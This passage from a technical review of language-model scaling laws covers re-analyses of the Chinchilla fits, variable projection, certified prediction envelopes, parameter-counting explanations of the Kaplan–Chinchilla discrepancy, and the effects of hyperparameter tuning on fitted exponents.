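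Asymmetry matters more for some other kinds of model. In simulations at the same budget, based on published fits, Approach 2 wasted 8.0% of that budget for a model of audio and text, and 10.1% for a multimodal model that uses only part of its network for each token.

### Variable projection

The obvious alternative is Approach 3, which has a reputation for being unstable because it searches over five parameters at once. On the most lopsided surface, Czech and colleagues found a condition number of about 3.5 × 10¹¹ for the full five-parameter problem, even with perfect data. A search routine can settle α and β quickly, then stop before finding the right A and B.

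Their remedy, variable projection, relies on the fact that E, A and B enter the formula linearly. For any fixed α and β, the predicted loss is

L = E·1 + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

which is an ordinary linear regression on two known quantities, N^(−α) and D^(−β). The method works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for α and β.
2. At each point, solve for the best E, A and B by least squares and record the remaining error.
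3. Start from the best point on the grid and refine α and β with a standard search, solving for E, A and B again at every step.

The search now has only two dimensions, and its condition number in the same example is about 11. A grid of 1,024 starting points has 32 values per dimension in a two-dimensional search, but only four per dimension in a five-dimensional search.

Czech and colleagues compared the methods on thousands of noisy simulated data sets with a lopsided surface and drifting grids. The worst error in the exponent for model size was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for Approach 3 as Hoffmann and colleagues set it up, and 34% for variable projection. Even in ideal conditions, with α = β and every grid centred correctly, the exponent from Approach 2 had about eight times the variance of the other two. Approach 2 fits a separate parabola to each budget, so it does not use the formula's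 constraint that all the valleys belong to one surface.

Variable projection and a carefully run Approach 3 had similar typical errors, so most of the improvement comes from fitting the full surface. These tests somewhat favour both methods because the simulated data came from the same formula that they fit.

An easier search also adds no information to the data. The condition number of 11 describes the search for α and β, so it does not show that the runs determine A and B well. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter and α is close to β, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are nearly proportional, and the least-squares step can separate A from B no better than the original search could.

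## Re-analyses of published training runs

Re-analysing real training runs can show whether the published numbers follow from them, although the true curve remains unknown. The best-known re-analysis of a scaling law concerns Approach 3 of the Chinchilla study, which fits E, A, B, α and β to all the runs at once.

### Recovering the runs from a graph

DeepMind did not release its runs as a table, but the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues includes a scatter plot of many of them. Each dot is one run, with training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and final loss shown by colour. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF to SVG, a format that lists each shape's coordinates and colour, and wrote a program to read the dots. Compute (C) and model size (N) give the number of training tokens (D), because C ≈ 6ND.

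The loss was the hardest value to recover. The colour bar has 256 shades and covers losses from 2 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, so one shade spans about 0.36% of the loss, or about 0.01 at a loss of 2.5.

This yielded 245 runs. Five had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. Besiroglu's team could not explain these losses and excluded all five from the main fit, leaving 240 runs.

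### Two sets of parameters

The team then followed the published procedure, with the same Huber threshold and grid of starting points. The original values below come from comments in the source file of DeepMind's paper, which gives more digits than the printed text, except for a, which is the printed value.

| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
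| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

B changed most, by a factor of five, but its standard error is so large that the difference is not significant. E and β each differ by about four standard errors. A joint test of all five parameters gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁸. This test assumes that the recovered runs are a random subset of DeepMind's, but the difference is so large that the conclusion does not depend on the exact p-value.

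The two fits imply very different optimal models. Besiroglu and colleagues put the original fit's optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The exact ratio depends on the compute budget and on rounding. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the allocation formulas give the following.

| Parameters used | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
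|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original, with all digits | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refit almost exactly recommends the model that DeepMind built, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

The problem was already visible in an appendix to the original paper. For a compute-optimal model with 67 billion parameters, Approach 2 predicted 1.7 trillion tokens and Approach 3 predicted 4.1 trillion. For one with 10 trillion parameters, the predictions were 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 favoured smaller models and attributed this to curvature in the data, combined with a Huber loss that gave low-compute runs little weight. The refit brings the approaches into agreement without changing the formula or the Huber threshold, so curvature is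 not needed to explain the disagreement.

The error would have wasted a moderate amount of compute. If the refit is right, a team that followed the original fit with unrounded values could have reached the same loss with about 11% less compute, and a team that used the rounded values printed in the paper could have used about 20% less. At Gopher's compute budget, these mistakes raise the loss by 0.003 and 0.007, less than the variation between random seeds.

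### How rounding one exponent spoiled the fit

The printed paper gives β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. This looks harmless, but β is an exponent applied to a very large number. For a run with 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding multiplies the data penalty by

(10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13

For a model with a billion parameters, the data penalty rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Rounding E and α offsets a little of this, and the predicted loss rises from 2.36 to 2.39 (1.3%). This is much larger than the Huber threshold of 0.1%. The error has the same sign for nearly every run, so the residuals are no longer centred on zero.

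Besiroglu and colleagues measured how much of the poor fit came from rounding. They turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution and computed the log-likelihood of the 240 runs under each set of parameters. It was 562 for the printed values, 838 for the original unrounded values and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for 276 of the 318 points between the printed values and the refit. The remaining 42-point difference is still statistically significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶).

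An error in β changes the data penalty by a fraction of about ln D times that error. At 10¹¹ tokens, ln D is about 25, so keeping the penalty accurate to 1% requires β to within 0.0004. Published scaling laws should therefore give their exponents to at least four decimal places, even if the statistical uncertainty is much larger. An error in β does no harm if B changes to match, but rounding changes β alone, so readers need the extra digits to reproduce the curve.

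### An interval that was too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent *a*. They refitted the formula to 100 samples, each containing 80% of the data, and took the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates. With a standard error of 0.018, an 80% interval should be about 0.046 wide, or 46 times as wide as theirs. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded this ratio to 50. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the published interval would take 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, while DeepMind had trained a little over 400.

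A reader could have found two inconsistencies in the original estimates without refitting anything. The original α and β give a = 0.2849/(0.3392 + 0.2849) = 0.4565, which lies outside the interval for a. The exponents a and b should also sum to 1, but the interval for b was 0.542 to 0.543, and the largest values in the two intervals sum to only 0.998.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the Chinchilla paper, later explained that the team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it made the objective and its gradient more than 400 times smaller. The values were already tiny, since a 1% error on one run adds only about 0.00001 to the sum. L-BFGS stops when either the gradient or the change in the objective between steps falls below a fixed threshold, so after averaging it stopped before reaching the minimum.

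The search for the best parameters stopped too early in both the main fit and the bootstrap refits. The refitted parameters therefore stayed close to their starting values whichever runs were in the sample, so the interval reflected how little the search had moved. Members of the replication team also reported online that they could reproduce the original scaling law from their recovered data by making the same mistake, which is good evidence for both the explanation and the accuracy of the recovered data.

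### A second extraction

Errors in reading the graph might still have widened the new interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this with a program that reads drawing instructions directly from a PDF. The plotting library Matplotlib writes each marker's position to ten decimal places, so the main source of error is the conversion from page coordinates to data values, which depends on the printed axis labels. Sun and Xiao put the resulting accuracy at three to four significant figures.

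A later re-analysis extracted 115 runs from DeepMind's graph of IsoFLOP curves, which shows loss on an axis instead of by colour. Refitting the Chinchilla formula to these runs gave an exponent a of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. The interval in the earlier replication, which used twice as many runs and read their losses from colours, was almost the same width, at 0.046. Misread colours are therefore unlikely to explain why the interval is so wide.

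Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the solution for the full data set, a common way to save time, instead of running a new search for each refit.

This explanation differs from Borgeaud's, but the two are compatible. A refit that starts at the original solution should still find the best fit for its resample if the search runs to the minimum, unless it gets stuck in another local minimum. If the search stops too soon, the refits all stay near their shared starting point, and the interval is falsely narrow. Early stopping can have this effect even when refits don't start at the original solution, since DeepMind's refits could all begin from the same grid. It also explains why the original E and β were wrong. Starting refits at the original solution can't explain that, because it assumes the original solution was correct. Borgeaud's account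 therefore explains DeepMind's result better. Sun and Xiao's experiment still shows that a bootstrap interval can be far too narrow even when the main fit is correct.

### What survived

The main conclusion of the Chinchilla study held up. The refitted a is less than one standard error from 0.5, so the data are consistent with increasing N and D by equal factors. The refit also agrees with Approaches 1 and 2; the published interval for Approach 2 ran from 0.462 to 0.534. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* analyzes the 245 recovered runs without using the Chinchilla formula and reports exponents of 0.482 for model size and 0.504 for data.

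Equal scaling is an approximate result, however, and other data can give different exponents. Czech and colleagues list three values of a that DeepSeek obtained by using Approach 2 on different text collections: 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578.

The published results also do not establish that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter holds when the five excluded runs are included. When Besiroglu and colleagues included them, B rose to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose to 0.452. They report that a stayed at 0.512 and that the best ratio was 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the α and β in the same table imply an a of 0.567, and the full set of parameters implies about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the table lists averages over bootstrap refits, which need not form a consistent curve.

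### Near-equal fits

Running the search to the end fixes DeepMind's mistake but still returns only one set of parameters. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much the forecasts could change with other parameters that fit the data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such fits the Rashomon effect.

They used four published scaling ladders:

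| Ladder | Runs | Largest compute in the fit (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Apple's runs on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Delphi, from the open Marin project | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

Mlodozeniec and Frei used Approach 3 to fit the full Chinchilla formula to the Llama 3 runs, whose IsoFLOP parabolas gave a doubtful optimum in the previous section. They started L-BFGS from 3,125 points and recorded the fitting loss (the average Huber loss over the runs). They then looked for other parameter values for the formula with the same or lower fitting loss, and picked those that gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

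The fits' highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Every fit was at least as good as the standard one by the standard criterion.

Those factors correspond to small errors in the loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.18, and at 300 times the largest IsoFLOP budget it is about 0.15. From there, 14 times as much compute would lower the total loss by a little under 3%, and 146 times as much by about 4%. A developer checking whether a large run is on track might accept a forecast with that error, but it can make a comparison useless when the developer is deciding which of two designs will be cheaper at scale.

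### Searching with guarantees

An ordinary search does not show how far its answer is from the best possible fit, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at a time.

They first rewrote the formula so that raising any parameter raises every predicted loss. For the size penalty, let N_min be the smallest model in the ladder and s = ln(N/N_min). Then

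A·N^(−α) = K·r^s, with K = A·N_min^(−α) and r = e^(−α)

Since s is never negative within the ladder, the penalty rises with both K and r. The data penalty works the same way, and E is added to the total.

A region of parameter values is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each parameter. Setting all the parameters to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction in the box for every run, and setting them all to their highest gives the highest. Suppose these predictions are 2.40 and 2.50 for a run with an observed loss of 2.55. Every fit in the box then misses that run by at least 2%. Averaging these minimum errors over all the runs, as before, gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

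The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one large box and test a few points in it to get a first candidate.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half along its widest side.
3. Test points in both halves, and keep any that beat the current candidate.
4. Discard a half if its lower bound is no better than the fitting loss of the best candidate.
5. Repeat until the smallest remaining lower bound is within a chosen tolerance of the best candidate.

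At that point, no fit inside the original box can improve on the candidate by more than the tolerance. The bounds are loose for large boxes because the best parameters for one run may be bad for another, but they tighten as the boxes shrink.

A variant of the search finds the range of forecasts among all near-best fits. To find the upper limit, it repeatedly takes the box with the highest possible forecast at the target scale, discards it if it cannot contain a near-best fit, and otherwise splits it. Once the box it takes contains only fits within a slightly looser tolerance, the highest forecast in that box is a guaranteed upper limit. Taking the box with the lowest possible forecast first gives the lower limit. Mlodozeniec and Frei call the resulting range a certified prediction envelope.

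### Poor optimization or ambiguous data?

Using these guarantees, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the standard procedure's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the minimum on the four ladders. More starting points usually improved the fit, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125 because the smaller grid was not a subset of the larger one and happened to include a better starting point.

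Part of this gap may come from the fault that Borgeaud described. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the fitting loss over runs and minimized it with L-BFGS at its default settings. They varied the number of starting points but not the stopping rules. Summing the loss or tightening those rules might have brought the standard fit much closer to the minimum, so the 180% figure does not necessarily reflect a limit of local search.

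The spread of 14 to 146 times has two causes. The first is poor optimization: if the standard fit is poor, many other fits can match it, and some of the spread would disappear with a better optimizer. The rest arises because different fits close to the minimum match the data about equally well. In ordinary least squares with normal errors, a 95% confidence interval for a forecast includes fits whose sum of squares exceeds the minimum by a fraction of up to about 3.84/n, where n is the number of runs. For these ladders, that is 3% to 5%. The Huber loss behaves somewhat differently, but by this standard a fit 2% above the minimum is about as credible as the best one, while a fit 180% above it is poor.

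To isolate the ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei simulated ten training runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2% noise. They fitted the three-parameter law E + A·C^(−α) and certified the minimum of the fitting objective. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, two fits within 1% of that minimum differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed for a given loss. Better optimization could not have removed this difference. With only ten runs, a confidence interval would also include fits much further than 1% from the minimum, so the statistical uncertainty is even wider.

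They chose the artificial data to produce near-equal fits, however, so the factor of 75 is weak evidence about typical ladders. The certificate guarantees only that no near-best fit of the chosen formula gives a forecast outside the envelope. If the formula is wrong, the actual result can still fall outside, as it does in this example. The true curve has no floor, and it breaks at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, where its exponent changes from −0.47 to −0.33. At 3 × 10²³ FLOPs its value is 0.045, but the certified envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239, so even the lower end is more than twice the true value.

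Certified envelopes also take a lot of computation. For the three-parameter law, each end of the envelope took less than a minute to calculate at each compute level. For the five-parameter Chinchilla formula, certifying the envelope to a useful tolerance required more computation than was available. The ranges for the four real ladders therefore come from an ordinary local search with 20 starting points. They can understate but not overstate the spread among fits that match the standard one, and nobody has yet certified how much of that spread would remain among fits close to the true minimum.

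### Errors in the recovered data

The re-analyses depend on reconstructed data. In April 2024 the blogger behind Shape of Code extracted the Chinchilla runs again, directly from the PDF, and obtained model sizes that differed from those of Besiroglu and colleagues by about 10%. The vertical axis has no tick marks, and the blogger had assumed that a line labelled 40 billion parameters was at exactly 40 billion. After an exchange with Besiroglu, the blogger used the neighbouring graph to work out that the line was at 39.55 billion, which removed the discrepancy. The reference points were near the top of a logarithmic axis, so a 1% error there grew to about 10% for the smallest models.

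In the blog's bootstrap, the mistaken sizes changed A from 482 to 370, which is less than one standard error, and changed E, α and β by no more than 0.02.

DeepMind's table of model sizes is ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from their listed dimensions. Sizes from a standard formula differed from the table for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Counting five attention matrices per layer instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 entries. Refitting the scaling law with the table's sizes or either recalculated set still gave a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

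They then distorted the sizes on purpose to see which errors would matter. Multiplying every N by the same factor c leaves α alone, because A can absorb the change:

A/N^α = A·c^α/(cN)^α

The best ratio of tokens to parameters takes a different value, but that value stays constant as compute grows. Adding the same number of parameters to every model's count distorts the fit more, because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio rose or fell with compute. The largest of these changes are extreme, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters. But leaving embeddings out of the parameter count is a real error of roughly this kind, and it matters most for the smallest models in a series.

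### Missing runs and missing scales

The published graphs also omit some runs. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, but the re-analyses recovered 245, 123 or 115 of them. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether the missing runs resemble the others. If they differ systematically, perhaps because they used other training lengths, neither a bootstrap nor a certified search can reveal the resulting bias.

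The studies also share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments. A peculiarity of the shared training runs, such as DeepMind's choice of text or learning rates, would affect every refit. Biologists had the same problem when one compilation of metabolic rates reused data on the animals in another.

Analysts can even reach different formulas from the same data points. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that two flexible methods, kernel regression and a small neural network, predict held-out runs better than the Chinchilla formula does. But the held-out runs were chosen at random from all 245, including the five outliers that the formula fits badly. Predicting a run from its neighbours tests interpolation, and flexible methods can interpolate well but still extrapolate poorly.

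*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) replaces N with a model's width and depth and fixes the exponents at 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for data. When the exponents are fitted instead, the estimates are 0.87 ± 0.06, 0.97 ± 0.20 and 0.34 ± 0.01. The paper calls these broadly consistent with the fixed values, although the width estimate is about two standard errors below 1. It also drops the ten runs with the least data, a number chosen because it minimized the uncertainty of the fit. That choice can make the remaining runs appear to follow the law more closely than new runs would.

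Refitting cannot extend the range of the original experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, their corrected fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Those budgets are more than 30,000 times the largest IsoFLOP budget, and the 4-to-40 range assumes that the Chinchilla formula still holds at that scale.

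## Controlled experiments: how training and fitting choices change the result

A re-analysis can only use existing training runs. To test whether a training choice caused a result, researchers have to train new models with that choice changed. They have done this most thoroughly for the disagreement between Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. over how to split a compute budget.

Kaplan's team found in 2020 that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73, so the number of tokens grows as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann's team put both exponents at about 0.5, a result known as the Chinchilla law. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model is 155 times as large and uses 6.5 times as many tokens under the Kaplan law, while both quantities grow about 32 times under the Chinchilla law. The Kaplan law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. The Chinchilla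 model then outperformed larger models trained with similar compute, which favoured the newer law but did not explain why the older one was wrong.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their scaling exponent differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so shorter runs ended before the learning rate had decayed. This raises the loss, but nobody had shown that it changes the exponent.

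### From 0.84 to 0.50 in four steps

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, two text collections, and 12 compute budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each budget, they found the best model size by interpolating between points on an IsoFLOP curve instead of fitting a parabola. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes.

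Kaplan's team had reported an exponent of 0.88 as measured, and 0.73 after a theoretical correction for using too large a batch (the text a model processes between updates). Porian and colleagues started from settings that reproduced the uncorrected result and changed one thing at a time. They kept all earlier changes except in the last row, where they removed the learning-rate decay. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

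| Setting | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) |
| Cost of the last layer included | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) |
| Tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) |

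The head, the last layer of a language model, turns the model's internal state into a score for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan's team left it out of both model size (N) and compute (C). This reduces the parameter count of the smallest model from 5.2 million to 0.33 million, a factor of 16, but that of the largest by only 8%. For each model, N and C shrink by the same factor, so its point on a log-log graph of N against C moves down and to the left along a line of slope 1. The points for small models move furthest, which makes the fitted line steeper.

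Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Training a model with 10 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes only 200 million tokens, so it would end an eighth of the way through the warm-up. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get past it, and at low compute budgets the best choice appeared to be a smaller model trained for longer. Larger budgets were unaffected, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it should. Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it has parameters.

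Hoffmann's team had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but doing so lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The final experiment reached an exponent of 0.497 without any decay, so decay cannot be the main explanation.

The remaining change was to the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Every model had until then used batches of 256 sequences and a peak learning rate of 0.003. Porian and colleagues used a search of 642 runs to derive rules for setting both. The rules gave the smallest model batches of 20 sequences and a learning rate of 0.013, and the largest model batches of 640 sequences and a learning rate of 0.0024. The old settings were about right for models of 200 to 450 million parameters but badly wrong for models of 5 million.

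When corrections are applied cumulatively, the apparent importance of each one can depend on the order. In one check, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and left out the head. The exponent was 0.717, close to Kaplan's corrected value of 0.73. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by about 0.12 when the other two errors are present and about 0.11 when they are absent, so its effect hardly depends on the order.

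The intervals in the table are narrow, and most exclude the estimates in the neighbouring rows. They measure how much the exponent would vary between repetitions with the same settings, not whether the settings were suitable. R² doesn't identify unsuitable settings either. On RefinedWeb, it was 0.999 for Kaplan's settings and 0.997 for the tuned ones. Chinchilla's budget is about 23,000 times the largest in these experiments. If lines with exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 agreed at the largest experimental budget, their predicted model sizes would differ by a factor of 30 at Chinchilla's budget.

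Kaplan's settings made the loss of small models too high, while leaving out the head made their compute look too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute under Kaplan's settings almost coincided with the tuned one. A team checking only the loss would therefore have missed the problem, and could have forecast the loss well but misjudged the best model size.

The hyperparameter search trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the Chinchilla result. To check this, Porian and colleagues used partly trained models from the search to estimate the exponent under ideal tuning at every token-to-parameter ratio. This moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. The hyperparameters, chosen using only RefinedWeb, also worked on OpenWebText2.

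### The explanation from parameter counting

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They began with the relation between a model's total parameters and its parameters without embeddings, N. In models of similar shape, depth and width grow together, so N is proportional to the cube of the width. The embedding table has one row per token in the vocabulary and is proportional to the width itself, or N^(1/3). Hence

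N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

Fitting this to DeepMind's list of models gave ω = 47,491. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, the two terms are equal. Substituting the total into the Chinchilla formula, while measuring compute as Kaplan's team did, gives

L = E + A/(N + ω·N^(1/3))^α + B·(6N/C)^β

The N that minimizes this loss is no longer a power law in C. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected parameters, Pearce and Song's equation gives the following local exponents.

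| Optimal size, without embeddings | Local exponent a |
|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.76 |
| 10⁵ | 0.83 |
| 10⁶ | 0.96 |
| 10⁷ | 0.85 |
| 10⁸ | 0.61 |
| 10⁹ | 0.54 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.52 |

Kaplan's models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and most of that range is in the steep part of the curve. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models in this range and fitted a single power law for optimal model size against compute. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original parameters. In the same simulation, fitting loss against compute without a term for irreducible loss gave an exponent of −0.069. Kaplan's team had reported −0.057. The corrected Chinchilla parameters imply −0.178, but that exponent is for the loss above the irreducible level.

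Pearce and Song tested this idea on five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. The models were tiny, with a context of only 16 tokens, and they report no uncertainty intervals. But differences in training can't explain the gap, because both exponents come from the same runs.

The two explanations agree that counting was a large part of the problem, but they differ on how much other causes contributed. Pearce and Song get from 0.5 to Kaplan's corrected 0.73 with counting alone, while Porian and colleagues got there by combining the counting error with the long warm-up. An experiment with tuned models, a suitable warm-up and only the head left out would show how much of their 0.717 came from each, but they don't list one. Pearce and Song's calculation also relies on the Chinchilla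 formula holding down to models of under a thousand parameters, far outside the range of DeepMind's data. Explaining the uncorrected value of 0.88 also requires the effect of tuning.

### What published studies report

Other researchers could identify these causes only because Kaplan's team had described its batch size, warm-up and counting method. Li and colleagues checked how often papers report such details.

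| Papers in the survey | Number |
|---|---|
| All papers | 51 |
| With a quantified scaling law | 45 |
| Describing the training setup | 40 |
| Defining the variables in the formula | 36 |
| Describing the curve fit | 28 |
| With analysis code | 19 |
| With the measured results or saved models | 17 |

The text of the survey also refers to code in 19 of 42 papers, without explaining why the total is smaller. On either count, readers cannot repeat the fit in most of these papers. Many of the fits also use little data. Most papers that reported the number of data points had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

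### Which choices moved the fit most

To see how much the missing details could matter, Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula many times, changing one choice at a time. They used the 245 runs recovered from DeepMind's graph, runs from Porian and colleagues, and their own new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The learning rate had one of the largest effects. In the paper's own models, the best learning rate was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at 1 billion. The paper compares a fit to models tuned at every combination of model size and amount of data with fits to models that all shared one learning rate, and describes the results as varying dramatically. The fit with the smallest residual error used a fixed rate of 0.001, which was too low for the small models. A close fit therefore does not show that the models were well tuned, because mistuned models can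 also follow a smooth curve.

The range of the data mattered about as much. Dropping every model above roughly 100 million parameters greatly changed the forecast of the best ratio of tokens to parameters. For budgets above 10²² FLOPs, fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18, and fitting only runs with at least 22 gave an optimum above 22. Each optimum fell within the range of the data used to fit it, so a researcher who tests only ratios on one side of 20 may simply recover the assumption that guided the choice of ratios.

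Adding checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, sometimes made the fits more stable. Checkpoints provide more data without more training runs, but those from one run share its random seed and hyperparameters, so a bootstrap that treats them as independent runs will give intervals that are too narrow.

The starting point of the numerical search changed the fitted law a lot for some data sets and little for others. With Porian and colleagues' runs, four of the five ways of choosing starting points gave nearly the same law. With the recovered Chinchilla runs, a search that began at DeepMind's published parameters ended almost where it began, although a search from the full grid of 4,500 points found a better fit. This is consistent with the early stopping that spoiled DeepMind's own fit.

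Changing the fitting loss, for example from Huber loss to squared error, mattered less than many other choices, but the recommended data budgets still varied widely. Most of the search algorithms converged to similar answers.

Li and colleagues show these comparisons as graphs and do not rank the choices by a common measure. Judging from their descriptions, the learning rate and the range of model sizes changed the forecast most. Both determine which losses go into the fit, so a better fitting routine cannot correct for a bad choice of either.

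Some of their other comparisons are harder to interpret because the standard is closeness to DeepMind's law, which is only an estimate. For example, setting α equal to β brought the results closer to that law, but this constraint forces the exponent a to be 0.5 whatever the data. They also tried Kaplan's formula, which consistently gave a single data point as the best amount of training data. They suggest that Kaplan's team may have left out details needed to fit it.

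### The warning about logarithms

Li and colleagues advise against taking logarithms to turn the fit into a linear regression, because this exaggerates errors at small values. They cite *Problems with fitting to the power-law distribution* (Goldstein, Morris and Yen, 2004), which concerns the distribution of a single variable. A scaling law relates loss to model size and data, so the article's result does not apply.

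The weighting of errors matters little for losses anyway, because they span such a narrow range, and Li and colleagues' own baseline compares the logarithms of predicted and observed losses. The linear formula they describe has a more serious fault:

log L = α·log N + β·log D + E

Undoing the logarithm gives a product of powers of N and D with no floor, whereas the Chinchilla formula is a sum that includes a floor. Replacing the Chinchilla formula with this product changes the curve as well as the weighting of errors, and the missing floor can make a long extrapolation badly wrong.

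### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling law requires. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size, they randomly sampled settings for seven hyperparameters, including batch size, learning rate and warm-up length, and took the best loss for each combination of model size and data.

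With four settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it forecast the larger models accurately only with 256. In every case, the forecasts were judged against the best results from the whole search, which included more than 800 settings at each of the four small sizes.

Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a share p of settings come that close, the chance that n random settings all miss is (1 − p)^n. With four settings, that chance is 72% for the small model and 27% for the large one. With 16, it is 27% and 0.5%. The same search effort therefore leaves small models further from their best loss. The target is also loose, since 0.1 bits per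 character is nearly 0.3 nats per token if a token averages four characters.

Their theory of random search explains how quickly the gap closes. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly as the square of the distance from them. All settings within ε of the best loss therefore lie within a distance proportional to √ε. If γ hyperparameters matter, those settings fill a share of the search space proportional to ε^(γ/2). The best of M random draws typically falls in a region with a share of about 1/M, which gives

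ε ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Four times as many draws reduce the gap by a factor of 16 if one hyperparameter matters, but only by a factor of 2.5 if three do. Lourie and colleagues estimated that γ, the number of hyperparameters that matter, declines towards one as models grow, so extra draws help large models more.

The figure of 256 is not a general requirement. The search covered four orders of magnitude in the learning rate alone, and an experienced team could choose four settings much better than a random draw would. Porian and colleagues got a good law from roughly 100 runs at each size they searched, and used fitted rules for the other sizes. The test also extrapolates only eightfold, from the largest size in the fit to 268 million parameters. Still, the experiment shows that a scaling law may fail at small sizes because of poor tuning, and that small models can follow a regular law once tuned.

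### Why counting matters in one study and not in another

Lourie and colleagues also found that the definition of model size makes little difference. They tried six definitions, which differed in whether they counted the embedding, the head and the compute used by attention, and all six gave a reasonable scaling law. This seems to contradict Pearce and Song, who attribute most of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws to how parameters were counted.

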